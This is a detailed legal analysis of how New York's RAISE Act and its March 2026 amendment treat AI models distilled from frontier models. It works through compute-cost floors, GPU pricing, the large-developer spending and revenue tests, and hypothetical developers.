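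Text-only distillation usually requires much less computing from the teacher. The same teacher would need about 4 × 10^21 operations, or some 2,800 GPU-hours at the assumed speed, to write 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. Generating text is less efficient than training, so the true figure could be several times higher, but the cost would still be a tiny fraction of $5 million. If a company bought the answers from the teacher's owner, it would have paid the price of a service rather than a cloud compute price.

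### Failed runs and training in stages

The word "final" most clearly excludes failed runs and experiments, which can be a large part of a project's compute. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), a paper on image generation, reports about 1.1 million GPU-hours for the whole project, including failed preliminary runs, and about 0.72 million for the experiments in the main paper. At $5 per GPU-hour, the whole project cost $5.5 million and the main experiments cost $3.6 million. The smaller figure covers several models, so the final run of any one of them cost less.

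The phrase is harder to apply when a successful model has gone through several stages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model's vocabulary | 139 |
| Further pretraining, main phase | 25,147 |
| Further pretraining, closing phase | 4,988 |
| Training on long documents | 4,977 |
| Supervised training on example answers | 17,205 |
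| Reinforcement learning | 763 |
| Compressing the finished model | 8 |

The total is about 53,000 GPU-hours. If "final training run" means the last stage of training, only the 763 hours of reinforcement learning count, or 1.4% of the total.

"Final training run" makes more sense as the whole sequence of training that produced the released model, excluding attempts the developer abandoned, than as the last stage alone. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the model's $5.576 million training cost into $5.328 million for pretraining, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for the later training that included distillation from R1. A developer that counted only the last stage would price V3 at $10,000 or less. The same definition of compute cost applied to teachers, so a $150 million model that ended with a short, cheap stage would have failed the $100 million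 test in paragraph (a), and very few models would have been frontier models.

Even on that reading, it is unclear whether some hours count. If a run goes wrong and the developer returns to a copy saved a week earlier, the lost week was part of the run but contributed nothing to the finished model. DeepSeek reported no such reversals for V3. The Indic model's account excludes retries, but for the long-document stage it includes time spent starting up and recovering from faults. A developer could probably have defended either including or excluding such time if it did so consistently.

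### Pretraining before distillation

Suppose a developer pretrains a student for $4 million and then distils a frontier model into it for $1.5 million. If both stages belong to the final training run, the compute cost is $5.5 million and the student is a frontier model. If only the distillation counts, the cost is $1.5 million and the student is exempt.

The regulator could argue that pretraining and distillation both count because the finished student depends on all the training it received, and because the cost test in paragraph (a) only works if it includes every stage. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the trigger by leaving distillation until the end. The developer could answer that engineers treat pretraining and distillation as separate runs, and that the legislature must have meant something when it replaced "training a model" with the "final training run". The regulator could reply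 that the change already has a meaning, since it excludes failed runs.

The regulator's argument is much weaker if the developer downloaded the starting model. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, or 2.4 million GPU-hours at the speed used here. At $4 an hour, that is $9.6 million. If that sum counted towards every student built on the model, s1 would have a compute cost of $9.6 million, although its researchers used about $28 of computing to train it. The floor would then exempt hardly any students built on large models, and the law would again cover the hobbyists and academics whom print B appeared to exempt. The words "cost incurred to pay for compute" also poorly describe training that someone else paid for years earlier.

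The most workable reading therefore counts the pretraining that the developer did itself to make the student, but not the training of a model it downloaded. On this view the $5.5 million student is a frontier model. The signed text had no rule for sharing costs, so it is unclear how this reading applies when a company pretrains one model for $4 million and distils it into five students. Each student would cost $5.5 million if the pretraining counted in full for each, but $2.3 million if the company divided the pretraining cost equally among them.

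Developers that distil during pretraining avoid the problem, because they have only one run to count. Meta trained Maverick this way. By the rule of thumb, the training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours at the assumed speed, or $6.1 million at $4 an hour. At that price, Maverick exceeds the five-million-dollar floor and would have been covered if its teacher had been large enough.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the March 2026 rewrite explicitly counts the computing used in both the original training run and later modifications. That rule concerns operations rather than dollars, and it doesn't show what the drafters meant in 2025, but it shows that the legislature could write a rule covering more than one stage of training.

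### Published training costs

A few developers have published enough to show what kind of model costs about $5 million. The figures below use a June 2025 H100 index price of $2.36, from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), and Spheron's figure of $5.19 for AWS reservations a year later. Every chip is priced as an H100, although DeepSeek used the H800, a version made for the Chinese market, and Apertus was trained on newer chips.

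| Model | GPU-hours | Price at which it reaches $5 million | Cost at $2.36 | Cost at $5.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | About 6 million | $0.83 | $14.2 million | $31.1 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $1.79 | $6.6 million | $14.5 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $2.38 | $4.96 million | $10.9 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 0.21 million | About $24 | $0.5 million | $1.1 million |

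These examples illustrate cost and do not show that any of the four met the trigger. V3 learned from an R1 model, but R1 was far too small to qualify as a teacher under paragraph (a).

DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million is about a tenth above the floor. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it measures roughly what the act measured, except that DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour instead of averaging published US prices. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt the company's numbers. The scaling formula tested earlier gives a similar number of hours, which makes the reported total plausible, but it can't show what DeepSeek spent on the work it left out. The same paper gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1-405B, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported.

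OpenAI released both gpt-oss models for anyone to download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller. The smaller model is below the floor at every price quoted above, while the larger could fall on either side, depending on the price. At the June 2025 index price, the larger model costs $4.96 million. Because 2.1 million is a rounded number, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.05 to 2.15 million hours, which gives a cost between $4.84 million and $5.07 million. A lawyer pricing a student that close to the floor would have needed the exact hours from the training logs, and the choice of index would still have affected the result more than the rounding.

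### Prices that move

The act valued compute at its price when training began, so identical students could have had different legal status if their developers started training them at different times. The H100 index that Crosley cites fell from $3.06 per GPU-hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. A run of two million GPU-hours would have cost $6.1 million at the first price and $4.7 million at the second.

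GPU rental prices rose in 2026, although when the legislature passed the bill it was reasonable to expect them to keep falling and the floor to exempt larger and larger students. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise for the H100 as demand for AI models surged. AWS raised its reservation prices by about 15% in January, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, and again in July. The signed text had no mechanism for adjusting the $5 million, so higher prices bring smaller students above the floor. At the speed used here, $5 million pays for about 2.9 × 10^24 operations at $2.50 an hour, but only 1.4 × 10^24 at $5.19.

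Newer chips do more in an hour, so the hourly price of a chip does not show by itself whether training is getting cheaper. Spheron lists AWS's reservation price for Nvidia's newer B200 at about $12.36 an hour, or 2.4 times the H100's. If the B200 trained the 30-billion-parameter student twice as fast, the run would take 625,000 GPU-hours and cost $7.7 million, against $6.5 million on the H100. If it were three times as fast, the run would cost $5.1 million. The choice of chip could therefore put a student near the floor on either side of it, even though the finished model would be the same.

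Advance reservations can also make the price a developer pays differ from the cost counted under the act. AWS charges the rate in force on the day a customer books, even if it raises its prices before the reservation begins. A developer that booked in June 2026 and started training in August would have paid the old rate, but the run's cost under the act would have been based on the August average.

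### The developer's own assessment

The definition left the calculation to "the person doing the training", who had to assess the cost reasonably. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, called this approach "as clear and generous as one could hope". The approach was generous, but it is hard to call clear because a developer could defend a range of prices.

Suppose the developer of the 30-billion-parameter student uses the $3.39 median and arrives at $4.2 million, while the attorney general uses AWS reservation prices and arrives at $6.5 million. Both figures come from real prices, and the AWS rate may suit a large run better. But the act's test was whether the developer's assessment was reasonable, so the attorney general would have had to show more than that its own method was better. A median of many providers' rates would probably have met that test. A developer that used the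 lowest marketplace price of $1.38 would have had a much weaker case, because one provider's lowest offer is not an average.

This freedom probably applied to estimates, such as the average price, but not to interpreting the statute. If a court decided that the final training run included pretraining, a developer that had left out $4 million in pretraining costs could not have defended its figure by showing that its reading was reasonable, and could only have asked for a smaller penalty.

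A developer could also have tried to stay under the floor, for example by splitting a $9 million distillation into two $4.5 million runs and counting only the second. If the second run simply continued the first, a court would very likely have treated them as one. The case would have been harder if the developer had released the model between the two runs and improved it a year later with new data.

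After print A removed the yearly report, a developer that decided its student cost $4.9 million did not have to tell the state, and the ban on knowingly false statements covered only documents the act required. The attorney general might have learned of the figure only after opening an investigation. By then cloud providers could have changed their prices several times, so a developer that hadn't saved the rates published the day training began would have struggled to show that its average was reasonable.

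## Checking whether the developer owed any duties

A developer whose student model met every part of the distillation trigger could still owe no duties, because the signed text imposed them only on a "large developer". The New York State Senate's copy defines this as a developer that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent over $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models.

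A company that trains its own paragraph (a) model meets both limbs at once, since such a model costs more than $100 million by definition. The spending limb therefore made a difference only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled from someone else's models.

### What counted towards the $100 million

Only spending on frontier models counted toward the total. If a company had spent $400 million on models that each fell just short of 10^26 operations, and $6 million on a student model distilled from another company's frontier model, its total would have been $6 million.

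A commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act* worried about a similar case, in which a hedge fund has spent $100 million on specialised models and an intern then distils a frontier model for a couple of hundred dollars. The commenter thought the $5 million floor kept the fund outside the Act, but the fund would have been outside it even without the floor. Its specialised models were not frontier models unless one of them passed the paragraph (a) thresholds alone, so the fund had spent only the intern's couple of hundred dollars on frontier models.

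The total had no time limit, so a company that spent $60 million on frontier models in one year and $50 million three years later would then have become a large developer, even if it had already withdrawn the older models.

Splitting the work between companies might not have avoided the act's duties. The act's definition of "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". If two sister companies had each trained ten students at $5.1 million apiece, each would have spent $51 million, but the attorney general could have argued that they were one person that had spent $102 million. The New York State Senate's March 2025 print would also have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability. The signed text left that provision out, so the state would have had to prove that the two companies were acting together.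 A shared owner and a shared set of teacher answers would have been good evidence of that.

### Universities and the New York link

Accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. Because the exemption depended on the activity, a university that distilled a model for a research project and later sold access to it would probably have lost the exemption for the sales. No one else had an equivalent exemption. The AI Alliance complained that the act made no exception for companies' research and development or internal use, and that the university exemption applied regardless of any danger from the models universities built. Both points are accurate, but few universities could spend $100 million on frontier training.

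The act applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a large developer could owe duties for one student model but not for another that it built and sold only in Japan. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) predicted that the word "operating" would create a national standard in practice.

The act did not say whether spending on models with no New York link counted towards the $100 million. A foreign company with twenty student models, only one of them available in New York, could have argued that the article didn't cover the other nineteen, so spending on them didn't count. The better reading is probably that the New York link limited only the duties, and that spending on all twenty counted because the $100 million was a measure of the developer's size, which doesn't depend on where it sells.

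### Four cases

The cases below assume that every teacher meets paragraph (a), every student meets the definition of knowledge distillation, and every model has a link to New York.

| Developer | Frontier models | Spending that counts | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with a $500 million teacher and a $6 million student | Both | $506 million | For both models |
| The same lab with a $3 million student | Teacher only | $500 million | For the teacher only |
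| Startup that spends $6 million distilling another company's model | The student | $6 million | None |
| Company with twenty students at $5.1 million each | All twenty students | $102 million | For the students |

The first and third rows list the same $6 million student, but only the lab, not the startup, had to write a safety protocol for it. The startup would have had to train sixteen more students at that price before it owed any duties.

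The last row corrects an example that Bores gave in his podcast interview, of 20 distillations at $5 million each. That company would have met neither threshold in the final wording, which required each student to cost more than $5 million and the total to be more than $100 million. At $5.1 million each, nineteen students cost $96.9 million, so the company owes no duties until it trains the twentieth.

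It is unclear what duties the company owed for the first nineteen students once it trained the twentieth. The main duties applied "before deploying" a model, and the company was not yet a large developer when it released those nineteen. But deploying included making a model available to others, which continues for as long as the model is on sale, and the duty to report incidents did not depend on the release date. The company would probably have had to bring every student still on sale under a protocol, and the signed text gave it no grace period. The March 2025 print required a company to publish a shorter protocol before training the model that would make it a large developer, but Print B does not.

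### The complaint about startups

In January 2026 the law firm BurgherGray published a critique of the act with a section on "the knowledge distillation trap". Its example was a startup with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation. According to the critique, that startup would need written safety protocols, annual reviews, five-year record retention and an incident reporting system, requirements designed for far larger companies.

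The signed text does not support this. The startup's model is a frontier model only if it costs more than $5 million. Even at $5.1 million, the startup would be $94.9 million short of the spending test, and a company with $30 million in capital cannot make up the difference. The critique never mentions the $100 million test. It instead uses a test from the later rewrite, which defines a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million, and describes the startup as far below that figure. The startup would therefore have owed no duties even under the firm's own definition. The same mistake undermines the firm's warning that a $1 million fine could threaten the existence of a company with $50 million in funding.

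Similar claims had circulated since the bill passed. The AI Alliance said on its campaign page that developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model, or on a model distilled from one, were "obligated by the Act". Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a real risk to smaller companies.

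Supporters responded by pointing to the spending test. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, said the law applied only to the largest AI companies, those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. LawAI (2025) observed that very few startups have compute budgets of $100 million or more. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, said the bill did not apply to smaller developers that modify existing frontier models. That is correct if "smaller" means below $100 million in frontier spending, but modifying someone else's model did not by itself exempt a developer, as the example of the company with twenty student models shows.

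The number of companies near the $5 million threshold was likely to stay small. *RTFB the RAISE Act* reports a guess from o3-pro, an OpenAI model, that by 2029 about six American companies would be training the very largest models and about six more would have spent over $5 million on a distillation. The model's suggestions were Cohere, then perhaps Databricks or Perplexity. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but even if it were right, crossing $5 million would not have given the second group any duties.

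### Buying a frontier model

A small company could have become a large developer by buying a frontier model. If a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient "shall be considered the large developer" from then on. The clause set no minimum size for the recipient. Suppose the lab in the first case sold its $6 million student on those terms to a company with ten employees. The buyer would need a protocol, test records and safeguards, even though it had never trained a model.

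The act is less clear about whether the seller must already be a large developer. The clause begins "If a person subsequently transfers", and "person" is the broadest term in the act. Read literally, the clause would create new duties if the startup in the third case, which owed none for its student model, sold that model to an equally small company.

The rest of the wording supports the opposite reading. "Subsequently" must refer back to an earlier event, and the definition opens with a person who has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million. "The large developer" also suggests an existing role that passes from one company to another. *RTFB the RAISE Act* takes this view, describing the buyer as someone who acquires full rights to the results of $100 million of training.

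But the narrower reading is hard to square with the exemption for universities, which comes directly before the transfer sentence. Suppose a university spends $150 million on a frontier model for academic research and sells all the rights to a spin-out company. Because of the exemption, the university was never a large developer. If the seller had to be one, the spin-out could take over the model and owe no duties. The drafters may have put the two sentences together to prevent this. The reading that handles both cases best requires the seller to have met the two limbs, whether or not it was exempt as a university. Under that reading, the spin-out owes duties and the company that bought the startup's student model does not.

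The transfer clause puts the duties on the recipient and doesn't affect the university's own exemption. Some lawyers read it instead as a limit on that exemption. The law firm Jones Walker told universities in an analysis that they were exempt only if they did not later transfer their rights to commercial entities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* similarly confined the exemption to research not later assigned to someone else.

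Companies could largely have decided by contract who owed the duties. A licence, however generous, was not a transfer of full rights, and neither was a sale in which the lab kept the right to use the model internally, so the lab would have remained the large developer. Buying all the shares in a lab would not have moved the duties either, since the lab would still have owned its models. A small company was most likely to owe the duties if it bought a model from a lab that was closing down. It would have needed the lab's old protocols and test records. The act did not require the seller to hand these over, so a careful buyer would have made the handover a term of the contract.

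If the ten-person company already had a $6 million student model of its own when it bought the frontier model, a literal reader could argue that it became "the large developer" in general and owed duties for both models. It is more natural to limit that status to the purchased model, because the text refers to the transfer of "the frontier model".

### Summaries that mixed the versions

Several law firms described a combination of rules that was never law. The signed text had the $5 million distillation clause but no revenue test, and the rewrite added a $500 million revenue test and removed the distillation clause. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive*, and said in a footnote that they were relying on reports of what the governor had negotiated. Jones Walker also combined them, after noting that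 it was describing the act as lawmakers had agreed to amend it. It correctly said that distillation alone would not bring a company under the act, but also said that distillation together with enough revenue would.

The combination can misclassify developers in both directions. A company with $600 million in revenue and a single $6 million student model would have had duties under it, but none under the signed text. It would also have exempted a company with $50 million in revenue and twenty student models at $5.1 million each, which the signed text covered. The second error is more serious because the company would have released its models without the required protocol.

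Other summaries relied on an outdated print of the bill. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original law as requiring an annual independent audit, protecting whistleblowers, and defining large developers partly by whether they spent more than $5 million on a single model. All three provisions are in the March 2025 print, but none is in the signed text. MultiState reported in June 2025 that lawmakers had removed the audit and whistleblower provisions. Bores told MultiState that his office thought New York labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

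Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* also refers to per-model and aggregate spending thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine includes the audit and lists $5 million of spending on distillation among the criteria for being a large developer, although in the signed text that figure determined only whether a student model was a frontier model. A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act* noticed that the link to the full text on the Senate's website opened the first version of a bill instead of the latest, which may have caused the confusion.

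For the lab with the $3 million student, using the wrong print of the bill changes the answer. Cooley's description of the distillation clause has no cost floor, so a lab relying on it would have prepared a protocol for a student that the signed text left out. The lab would have spent money unnecessarily but not broken the law. Accurate summaries were available. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* and A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* all give both parts of the large-developer test.

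### What covering the student added

The lab with the $500 million teacher was a large developer whatever it did next. If its student cost $6 million instead of $3 million, the lab owed these further duties:

| Provision | Effect for the student |
|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | The lab had to have one that covered the student, and publish a redacted copy, before deployment |
| Test records | It had to keep details of its tests on the student for as long as the student was deployed, plus five years |
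| Safeguards | It had to put appropriate protections against critical harm on the student as well as the teacher |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | It could not deploy the student if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the teacher was safe |
| Incident reports | It had 72 hours to report a safety incident affecting the student |
| Penalties | It faced up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one |

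The lower of the two maximum penalties was more than the student model had cost to train. The act set the higher maximum, $30 million, for "any subsequent violation" and did not tie the count to a particular model, so a lab that had already violated the act over its teacher model would probably have faced that maximum for its first violation over the student. A court would still have had to base the actual penalty on the severity of the violation.

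A lab may even have owed duties for its teacher before the student existed. Under the act, "deploy" meant using a frontier model as well as making it available to others. It excluded use for training or developing "the frontier model", for evaluating that model or other frontier models, and for complying with the law. A lab that runs its teacher to write training data for a student is using the teacher, not training or evaluating it. The lab can say that the student is the frontier model it is developing if the student will cost $6 million, but not if it will cost $3 million. Read literally, the act required a protocol for the teacher before the lab could distil from it into the $3 million student, even if no customer would ever have access to the teacher. The lab could fairly reply that the drafters meant to exclude ordinary development work. The situation is realistic, since Meta used Behemoth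 to teach Maverick before Behemoth had finished training.

The act's wording supports using one protocol for both teacher and student. The cybersecurity part of the definition refers to the "frontier models" within the developer's control, and the annual review had to account for changes in the capabilities of "their frontier models". These plurals suggest that one document can cover several models. But the protocol also had to describe in detail how the developer would evaluate whether "the frontier model", in the singular, posed an unreasonable risk. A shared document with a separate testing section for each model satisfies both the plural and the singular wording.

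The separate sections would have mattered most when a lab released the two models differently. A lab that sold access to the teacher but posted the student's weights online would have had to plan tests of what strangers could do by modifying the student, and could have planned less of this testing for the teacher.

Sharing one protocol between the teacher and the student had some drawbacks. The lab had to republish it after any material change resulting from its annual review, even if the change concerned only the student. The lab also had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as "a frontier model" was deployed, plus five years. If the lab withdrew the teacher in 2027 and the student in 2030, it would have had to keep the shared protocol until 2035.

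Few developers can have acted on any of this. By its own terms, the signed text took effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and the governor signed its replacement eight days later.

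## Distilled models after the March 2026 amendment

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S8828, repealed the entire article, including its definition of a frontier model, and substituted a new article modelled on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The new article has no distillation trigger and does not define knowledge distillation.

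The amendment also dropped the requirement that a developer describe how it tests whether its model could help create another frontier model. It removed unauthorised use of a model from the list of reportable incidents, so a laboratory that catches an outsider collecting millions of its model's answers will not have to report this to the state on that ground alone.

The two sponsors of the original act also sponsored its replacement. Bores introduced it in the New York State Assembly on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version two days later. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) shows that the bill passed its first chamber on 28 January and its second on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

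### Why the clause went

Hochul explained her objections in a memo accompanying her December signature. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the bill as a whole, but her complaint would fit the distillation clause well, since the clause didn't define "smaller" or "similar" capabilities.

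The memo then lists the changes she had agreed with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces that passage, which covers published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office. The closest it comes to distillation is a promise that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of what the developer knew. S8828 does not include this provision, and a modified model is different from a separately trained student model.

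The legislative findings at the start of S8828 do not explain the deletion either. They discuss transparency, incident reporting and the risks of advanced AI but do not mention distillation or training costs.

The only documented aim is the general one of matching California. Hochul said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. DLA Piper's 2025 comparison of the two laws noted that California's definition had never included distillation.

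The negotiations suggest that the distillation clause could have been dropped without anyone having a specific reason to remove it. According to City & State (2025), Hochul's opening draft closely copied SB 53, which California had changed significantly at the urging of large AI developers. The draft therefore lacked the clause from the start. Legislators would have had to bargain to restore it, and they won other concessions instead. There is no public record of whether they tried to save it.

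### Whether the old clause was ever in force

The ninetieth day after the signing of the original RAISE Act was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed S8828. Two of S8828's closing sections determine what happened in between.

Section 3 replaced the words about the ninetieth day with "January 1, 2027". Under section 5, that change took effect immediately, but the repeal and replacement of the old article take effect only when the signed text does. Neither section contains retroactive wording.

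The most natural reading is that the distillation clause was in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March. S8828 then suspended it until 1 January 2027, when the old article will come back into force and cease to apply at the same moment.

A developer could argue that the clause was never in force, because the law now gives 2027 as the 2025 act's starting date. But courts usually expect clear wording before they apply a statute retroactively, and S8828 has none.

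The opposite argument is that a legislature can't postpone something that has already happened. On this view, the old article stayed in force after 27 March because its repeal doesn't take effect until January. The words allow this reading, but it would leave section 3 with almost no purpose. Cooley and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) both give 1 January 2027 as the effective date, and neither suggests that developers owed duties under the old text before then.

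The gap was probably an accident of timing. If Hochul had signed the bill by 18 March, section 3 would have postponed the old act before it took effect. The legislature finished with the bill a week before that date, but LegiPlex dates its enrollment, the step before a bill goes to the governor, to 20 March.

A large developer that offered a distilled frontier model for sale without a safety protocol during those eight days may in principle have broken the law. A lawsuit is very unlikely because the state had already agreed to replace the rules and any court would consider that when setting a penalty.

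### What the amended definition counts

From 1 January 2027, the definition of a frontier model no longer includes a cost test. It covers any foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad set of data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks.

The count includes the original training run and later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page is worded almost identically.

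Under the March 2026 amendment, the operations used in each stage of a model's training are added together, and distillation can be one of those stages. The signed text didn't specify whether to add them. If a developer pretrains a student with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then uses 8 × 10^24 to distill a teacher into it, the student's total is 1.03 × 10^26 and it qualifies.

A second definition determines who owes duties. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the threshold. The threshold of 10^26 operations therefore applies to both the model and the person's own use of computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on someone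 else's model are not frontier developers.

### Three distilled students

The table applies the definition to three students. The first is the 30-billion-parameter student whose cost was compared earlier with the $5 million floor. The second has 400 billion parameters and learns from 45 trillion tokens. The third begins as the 500-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier examples, which took 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer prunes it by deleting part of the network and keeping the remaining weights, then distils the original into the smaller version to restore performance lost in pruning.

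| Student | Operations counted | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, trained separately | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion parameters, trained separately | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Teacher pruned to 250 billion parameters, then distilled on 1 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^24 without the teacher's original run, or about 1.04 × 10^26 with it | Arguable |

The first student would need about 56 times as much training to reach the threshold, or roughly 556 trillion tokens of text at its present size. At the speed and $4 price used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $278 million. A student that would previously have been a frontier model at just over $5 million now needs that much training of its own to qualify.

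The second student qualifies because of its size and would qualify even without a teacher. Its developer doesn't have to ask who owned the teacher, how large the teacher was or whether the student ended up with similar abilities.

The pruned student is a harder case because its weights came directly from a frontier model. A regulator would argue that the teacher is the "preceding foundation model", that pruning and distillation are material modifications of it, and that the definition therefore requires counting the original training run. The developer would reply that the pruned network is a new model that never had a training run of that size, and that much of the earlier computation went into weights that pruning removed.

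One compromise is to count the teacher's run in proportion to the weights that survive. Half of 1.02 × 10^26 is 5.1 × 10^25, and adding the later distillation gives about 5.3 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. But the statute has no rule for such a discount. It also refers to a "preceding" model, which suggests that the drafters expected the finished model to differ from the one it came from. The regulator's argument is therefore somewhat stronger, but it weakens as the developer deletes more of the network. If only 2% of the weights remained, few people would describe the result as the same model with modifications.

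The answer matters mainly when the teacher's own developer does the pruning. Suppose an outsider downloads the 500-billion-parameter model, prunes it and spends 1.5 × 10^24 operations on distillation. The result may be a frontier model, but the outsider is not a frontier developer because it has used only a small fraction of the computing power needed to qualify as one. Nobody would owe a transparency report for that student unless the original developer also released it.

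The teacher's developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A pruned copy could be such a version even if its own count of operations is disputed. The report can be part of the model card that many companies already publish, so writing one would usually take less work than arguing about whether it was necessary.

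### The teacher's computation

The 30-billion-parameter student would cross the threshold if its count included the 1.02 × 10^26 operations used to train its teacher. The wording gives little support for including them, because the threshold applies to the computing used to train the model in question. This student's training used 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

The rule about a preceding foundation model does not close the gap. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights of an existing model. Ordinary distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and trains a student that starts either from scratch or from another model. The teacher therefore does not "precede" the student in the sense that an untuned model precedes its tuned version.

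The legislative history supports the same reading. The signed text had a separate paragraph covering models distilled from frontier models, and the legislature removed it. A court would hesitate to read that coverage back into the amended definition. A regulator could answer that the legislature was copying California and never considered the effect on distilled models, but that is a weak basis for extending a law with financial penalties.

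It is less clear whether the computation spent running the teacher counts. If the teacher supplies probabilities while the student trains, this computation could count as "computing for the original training run" of the student. For the 30-billion-parameter student, running the teacher takes 10^25 operations and raises the total to 1.18 × 10^25, only 12% of the threshold. A teacher of this size would have to process 100 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations on its own. Counting the teacher's computation could therefore put a student over the threshold if it was already close, but not a small one.

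A large company must still consider some of the risks of using a frontier model as a teacher. Under the amended text, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company that runs an unreleased teacher only to write training data has not deployed it. But the company's published framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The company must also send summaries of any assessments of that risk to the state, normally every three months. These duties concern the teacher's behaviour inside the company and do not require the company to test the student.

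### The revenue test

The amended text classifies frontier developers by revenue instead of by spending on computation. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, include summaries of its risk assessments in its transparency reports, file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the new office's costs. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause refers only to failures by large frontier developers.

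The table compares the old and new tests for five hypothetical developers. Every teacher meets both versions of the definition, every student uses fewer than 10^26 operations, and every model has a link to New York.

| Developer | Signed text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion in revenue, a $500 million teacher and a $6 million student | Duties for both models | Duties for the teacher only |
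| $600 million in revenue and one $6 million student | None | None |
| $50 million in revenue and twenty students at $5.1 million each | Duties for all twenty | None |
| $700 million in revenue and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $90 million | None | Full duties for the model |
| No revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations for $800 million | Full duties for the model | Basic duties only |

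The amendment narrowed the law in some respects, but it also brought in the company in the fourth row, which the signed text did not cover because its model cost less than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the old cost test would have excluded more models of this kind.

The last row shows a weakness unrelated to distillation. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train one of the world's largest models before it sells anything. Such a laboratory was a large developer under the spending test, but under the revenue test it doesn't become one until the year after its sales pass $500 million, unless it has an affiliate with enough revenue.

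A developer can also move between the two groups, because the test uses only the previous year's revenue. A developer with $450 million in revenue in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Under the signed text, past spending counted permanently.

### What the state gave up and what it got

The strongest case for the amendment is that developers can now settle most coverage questions from their own training records, usually before training starts. They no longer need to get another company's figures for the teacher, decide whether a student with 65% of the teacher's score is "similar", or average cloud prices that range from under $2 to over $11 an hour. A company that already complies with California's law can use the same count of operations in New York. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the "clearer expectations" for companies that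 operate in several states, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws as identical in scope apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's.

The loss depends on who distils the model. It is fairly small for the laboratory in the first row of the table, because the laboratory still has to assess its teacher, which will usually be the more dangerous model. The laboratory no longer has to check whether the student refuses fewer harmful requests than the teacher, or whether publishing the student's weights creates risks that the teacher's access controls had prevented.

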